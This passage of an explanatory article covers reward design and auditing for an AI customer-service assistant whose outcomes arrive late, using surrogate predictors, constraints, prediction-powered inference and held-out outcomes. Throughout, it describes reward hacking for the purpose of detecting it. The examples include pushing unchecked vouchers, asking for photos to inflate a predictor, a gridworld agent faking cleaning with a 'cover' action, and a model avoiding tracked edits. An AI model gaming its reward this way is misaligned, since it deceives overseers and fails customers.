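A better rule depends on why the record is missing. If the shop still has time to pay, the developer should wait to assign the reward. If seven days have passed without a payment, the task counts as a failure. If the customer only asked how refunds work, there will never be a payment, and the developer has to use a judge or the customer's reaction.

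The developer should use the customer's request to decide which case applies, before looking at what the assistant did. Otherwise, the assistant could gain by talking people into vouchers instead of refunds, because the payment system checks refunds but nobody checks vouchers.

### Predicting Friday's payment on Monday

Another design uses a surrogate index as the reward, which is a prediction of a late outcome from early signals. Suppose the shop had paid 5% of past refunds with the status "awaiting photo" and no photo, and 90% of those with a photo. On Monday evening, the quick promise would then earn 0.05 and the photo request 0.90. This is the same ranking the hierarchy gives, but it is available four days earlier.

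The model estimates each missing value instead of filling in a fixed guess. The quality of these estimates depends on the cases the model learned from. If the shop traces payments only for customers who complain, the model learns only what happens to those customers. The developer therefore needs the true outcome for a random sample of customers, including those who stopped responding.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that in 200 tests at Netflix, predictions from two weeks of data led to the same release decision as two months of data about 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but training a model to raise its predicted score is a much harder test of the predictor than choosing between two finished versions.

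*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts generally found that predictions of long-term results from short-term ones work only for experiments similar to those used to build the predictions. One described how a company can make a predictor unreliable by trying to raise it. If people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, the company might send everyone a notification every seven days, which raises activity at 7 days but not at 60.

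The kettle predictor could fail the same way. If photos raise the reward, the assistant may start asking for photos of parcels that never arrived. The shop would need to keep retraining the predictor on new outcomes.

The experts also preferred simple predictors, and often found it hard to improve on an early measurement of the outcome itself, such as using activity in the first week to predict activity months later. This favours one well-understood signal, like the status of the refund, over a formula with dozens of inputs whose changes nobody can explain. However, early measurements are of little use for rare events, and a customer may request only one refund in several years.

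### Keeping one measure above a floor

A *constraint* limits one measure while training improves another. In Safe RLHF, a method that scores helpfulness and harm with separate models, the developer maximises the expected reward E[*r*] subject to

E[*c*] ≤ τ

where *c* is the cost, or harm, of a reply and τ is the limit. The full objective, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) sets out, also penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point. A limit can equally be a minimum level of performance, as in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026).

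Developers commonly enforce the limit with a weight that changes during training. Suppose the shop wants the highest possible ratings while resolving at least 60% of requests. Its reward is the rating plus *m* times the resolution label. *m* rises while the measured resolution rate is below 60% and falls while it is above, but never below zero. Better ratings therefore can't permanently make up for a resolution rate below 60%, whereas they could if *m* were fixed.

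However, resolving more requests than the floor requires may add nothing to the assistant's reward. An assistant that resolves 75% of requests could drop to 60% if this pleased customers. The shop would do better to maximise resolution and set the floor on a safeguard instead, such as the share of customers who reach a person when they ask for one.

An average can also hide poor service to one group. If 900 of 1,000 requests are easy and 100 are refunds, an assistant that resolves 65% of the easy ones and 15% of the refunds still reaches 60%. Refunds therefore need their own minimum resolution rate. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) adds that the usual adjustable weight guarantees the limit only on average, so the released model may still miss it.

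A developer can check a floor by labelling a random sample of conversations, which is enough to estimate an average. But training needs a score for each conversation to determine which behaviour to change, so the developer has to score the unlabelled ones with one of the other designs.

A constraint can also cap a proxy. Moskovitz and colleagues adjust the weights so that each reward model stays within the range where it is a useful guide. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that the developer finds this range by first training a model to maximise the proxy alone and comparing its progress with a more trusted score. The shop would cap polite endings at the point where more of them no longer came with more paid refunds, which it can find only by measuring the refunds.

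### An audit of 500 conversations

In each of these designs, a judge or predictor may decide most of the cases. A developer can estimate its overall error by finding out what really happened in a small random sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula:

θ̂ = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(x̃ᵢ) − (1/*n*) Σ (*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ)

The first term is the judge's average verdict *f* on *N* conversations whose outcome nobody has checked. The second is its average error on *n* audited conversations, where *y* is 1 if the task was done and 0 if not.

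Suppose the judge marks 74% of 100,000 conversations as successful. In an audit of 500 conversations, it marks 75% as successful, but the auditors find that only 63% were. The judge overestimates the success rate by 12 points in the audit, so the corrected estimate for the 100,000 conversations is 74 − 12 = 62%.

The 95% interval around this estimate is

θ̂ ± 1.96 √(σ²_{f−y} / *n* + σ²_f / *N*)

where σ²_{f−y} is the variance of the judge's errors and σ²_f the variance of its verdicts. If the judge accepted 75 failures and rejected 15 successes among the 500, σ²_{f−y} is about 0.166 and the margin is 3.6 points. The table compares this with using either source alone.

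| Evidence | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 74% | ±0.3 points |
| Audit alone | 63% | ±4.2 points |
| Judge corrected by the audit | 62% | ±3.6 points |

The judge's margin of error is tiny because it covers only chance variation, not the judge's bias. Combining the two sources gives about the same precision as auditing 700 conversations without a judge.

A poor judge can make the estimate less precise than the audit alone. If it had accepted 125 failures and rejected 65 successes, its average error would still be 12 points, but the margin would be 5.3. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by reducing the judge's influence. The same estimate can be written as

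63% + *k* × (74% − 75%)

With *k* = 1 this gives 62%, and with *k* = 0 it does not use the judge. PPI++ sets *k* from the data and reports that the result is essentially never worse than the audit alone.

The correction works only if the audited conversations are typical of the rest. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, a practical guide by Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), also warns against auditing with the data that trained the judge. The judge makes fewer mistakes on conversations it was trained on, so the interval is too narrow. A developer who retrains the judge on audited cases therefore needs a fresh sample for the next estimate.

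Missing outcomes are more serious, because no version of the method removes the bias if the conversations without an outcome differ from the rest in ways the data can't explain. Suppose the auditors can establish the truth for only 400 of the 500 conversations, and find 252 successes. The true success rate for all 500 could be anywhere from 50%, if the other 100 all failed, to 70%, if they all succeeded. Phoning more of those 100 customers would help more than adding 100,000 verdicts from the judge.

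### Repeating the audit after each update

A new version of the assistant may produce mistakes that the judge is better or worse at catching. Suppose the judge's average rises from 74% to 78% after an update. With the old 12-point correction, the assistant appears to improve from 62% to 66%. But if a new audit shows that the judge is now 18 points too generous, the true figure is about 60%, and the update probably made the assistant worse.

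An audit requires people to establish every outcome, so a developer may want to reuse an old one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes another correction, which uses how often the judge accepts successes and rejects failures. In the example, these rates are 95% and 59%, and the corrected estimate is 61%. If the rates depended only on the judge, the developer could apply them to every new version of the assistant. The paper calls the assumption behind this reuse mild and realistic.

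*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly that assumption can fail. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions with known answers, and a larger model judged their responses. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with error rates from one shared sample put Gemma 33 points behind, because the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. With a separate audit for each model, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

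The biology questions were an extreme case, and a better judge would do less damage. But a developer can only find out whether the error rates have changed by auditing the new version.

As with hidden checks, comparing versions takes large samples. Auditing 500 conversations from each version leaves a margin of error of about 5 points on the difference, and cutting that to 2 points would take around 3,200 conversations per version. For a small update, it may make more sense to audit only the kinds of request it affects.

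### An outcome left out of training

An audit can find errors in the judge, but the developer's definition of success may also be incomplete, so it helps to keep at least one outcome out of the reward. The online shop could train on payments and reactions, then check the result against the share of customers who later dispute the charge with their bank.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) compares two simulated cleaning agents, one trained on a proxy reward alone and the other trained with an added constraint against gaming it. Both finished with a proxy reward of 23. The first had a true reward of 0 because it used its "cover" action twice and delivered nothing, while the second had a true reward of 2 out of a possible 4. A developer who saw only the proxy reward would have thought the two agents equally good.

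Held-out outcomes are most informative in an A/B test that continues after the session. The developer should assign each user, rather than each session, to a version, so that someone who returns with the same problem gets the same version. The comparison must also include people who never come back. Sigerson and colleagues note that short experiments tend to overrepresent very active users.

How long to follow them is a matter of judgement. The experts in that study considered it rare for an effect to change direction over time, but they listed changes to content quality among the exceptions. When Facebook removed some of its quality rules for a random group of users, the group saw about 0.4% more items after one month but was less active than other users after two years. In another experiment, Facebook sent fewer and more relevant notifications. Time spent fell at first but was higher than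 in the control group after a year.

An update that makes an assistant less accurate but more pleasant resembles these exceptions. A week may be enough to test a layout change, but after changing the reward, the developer should keep a small group of users on the old version for months.

Long-term outcomes are noisy, so a developer may have to weigh an uncertain result against a precise proxy. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026), a paper from Netflix, derives how much weight to give each. The true outcome gets more weight as the experiment grows, and the proxy gets more if the two have moved together in past experiments. In the setting Chou simulated, where the true effects on the two measures had a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives the proxy about 99% of the influence with 1,000 users per group and 56% with 20,000, after adjusting for the measures' scales.

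The developer should also monitor what the assistant does. Cursor noticed that its model was avoiding edits because the company tracked how often the model made them. The table lists four rates and, for each, a possible harmful cause of a rise and of a fall.

| Rate | If it rises | If it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Handoffs to staff | The assistant gives away tasks it could do | It keeps people from reaching staff |
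| Clarifying questions | It avoids committing to an answer | It guesses |
| Refusals | It turns down possible tasks | It bluffs about impossible ones |
| Sessions that end within two turns | People give up sooner | It draws out simple tasks |

Each change may also be harmless. A faulty batch of kettles would increase handoffs even if the assistant hadn't changed, so the developer should compare versions over the same period and on the same kinds of request. An unexplained change is a reason to read a sample of conversations. Adding a penalty for every rate to the reward would train the assistant to optimize the rates themselves, making them less useful as warnings.

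### Coming back with the same problem

OpenAI treats return visits as evidence that ChatGPT is useful, but people also return because their problem isn't solved or because they have stopped doing a task themselves. Splitting returns by task helps distinguish these reasons. For example, the developer could randomly assign 1,000 users to each of two versions and follow them for a week.

| | Version A | Version B |
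|---|---|---|
| Users who returned | 300 | 330 |
| With the same task | 60 | 120 |
| With a new task only | 240 | 210 |

Version B does better on total returns, but twice as many of its users came back with an old problem and fewer came back with only new ones.

To make the split, the developer has to match each return visit with the user's earlier requests. In customer service, an order number or device is often enough to do this. Elsewhere, a model can compare the two requests, and people can check a sample of its decisions. The developer should also distinguish a repeated step from the next one. For example, a user who uploads another form for the same tax filing is making progress, but a user who asks again why the first form won't upload is still stuck on the same step.

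Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bing deliberately made its results less relevant for some users. Those users put more effort into refining their queries for the same task, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. An increase in same-task returns may therefore be an early warning of a fall in visits.

A user who returns with new tasks may still depend on the assistant. A pupil who brings it every equation has a new task each time, and so does a teacher who uses it to save an hour on every lesson plan, so their visit logs look the same. Whether this dependence is harmful depends on what the person wants to be able to do. An unaided exercise would show whether the pupil is learning, but the teacher may not want to write lesson plans alone.

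### The privacy cost of following users

To measure outcomes after a session, the developer has to collect data about people beyond the chat itself. The shop has to connect the conversation with a payment to find out whether the kettle refund arrived. It has to link the chat to a phone number to detect a second attempt by phone, and keep that link until the window closes. A general-purpose assistant's links would be even more sensitive, because the same person may have asked it about an illness, a divorce and a job application.

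A hierarchy that uses payment records in training has to look up every refund, whereas an audit needs the outcomes of only 500 conversations. A developer could therefore follow a random sample of users closely and leave everyone else's sessions unlinked, but this would widen the margin of error and provide less direct training data.

The shop can also limit the data it moves between systems. The payment system could receive a temporary code for the order and return only "paid" or "not paid". Once the label exists, the shop can delete the code. This protects the customer's card and bank details but not the conversation, which the developer still stores for training and which may identify the customer by itself.

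Asking permission is fairer to users, but it makes the sample less representative. People who refuse may be the ones who trust the developer least, perhaps because the assistant has failed them before. The developer can report how many refused and the range of estimates their outcomes could produce, as with the 100 untraceable conversations in the audit. If that range is too wide to tell which of two versions is better, the developer can pay for a larger voluntary follow-up or accept not knowing.
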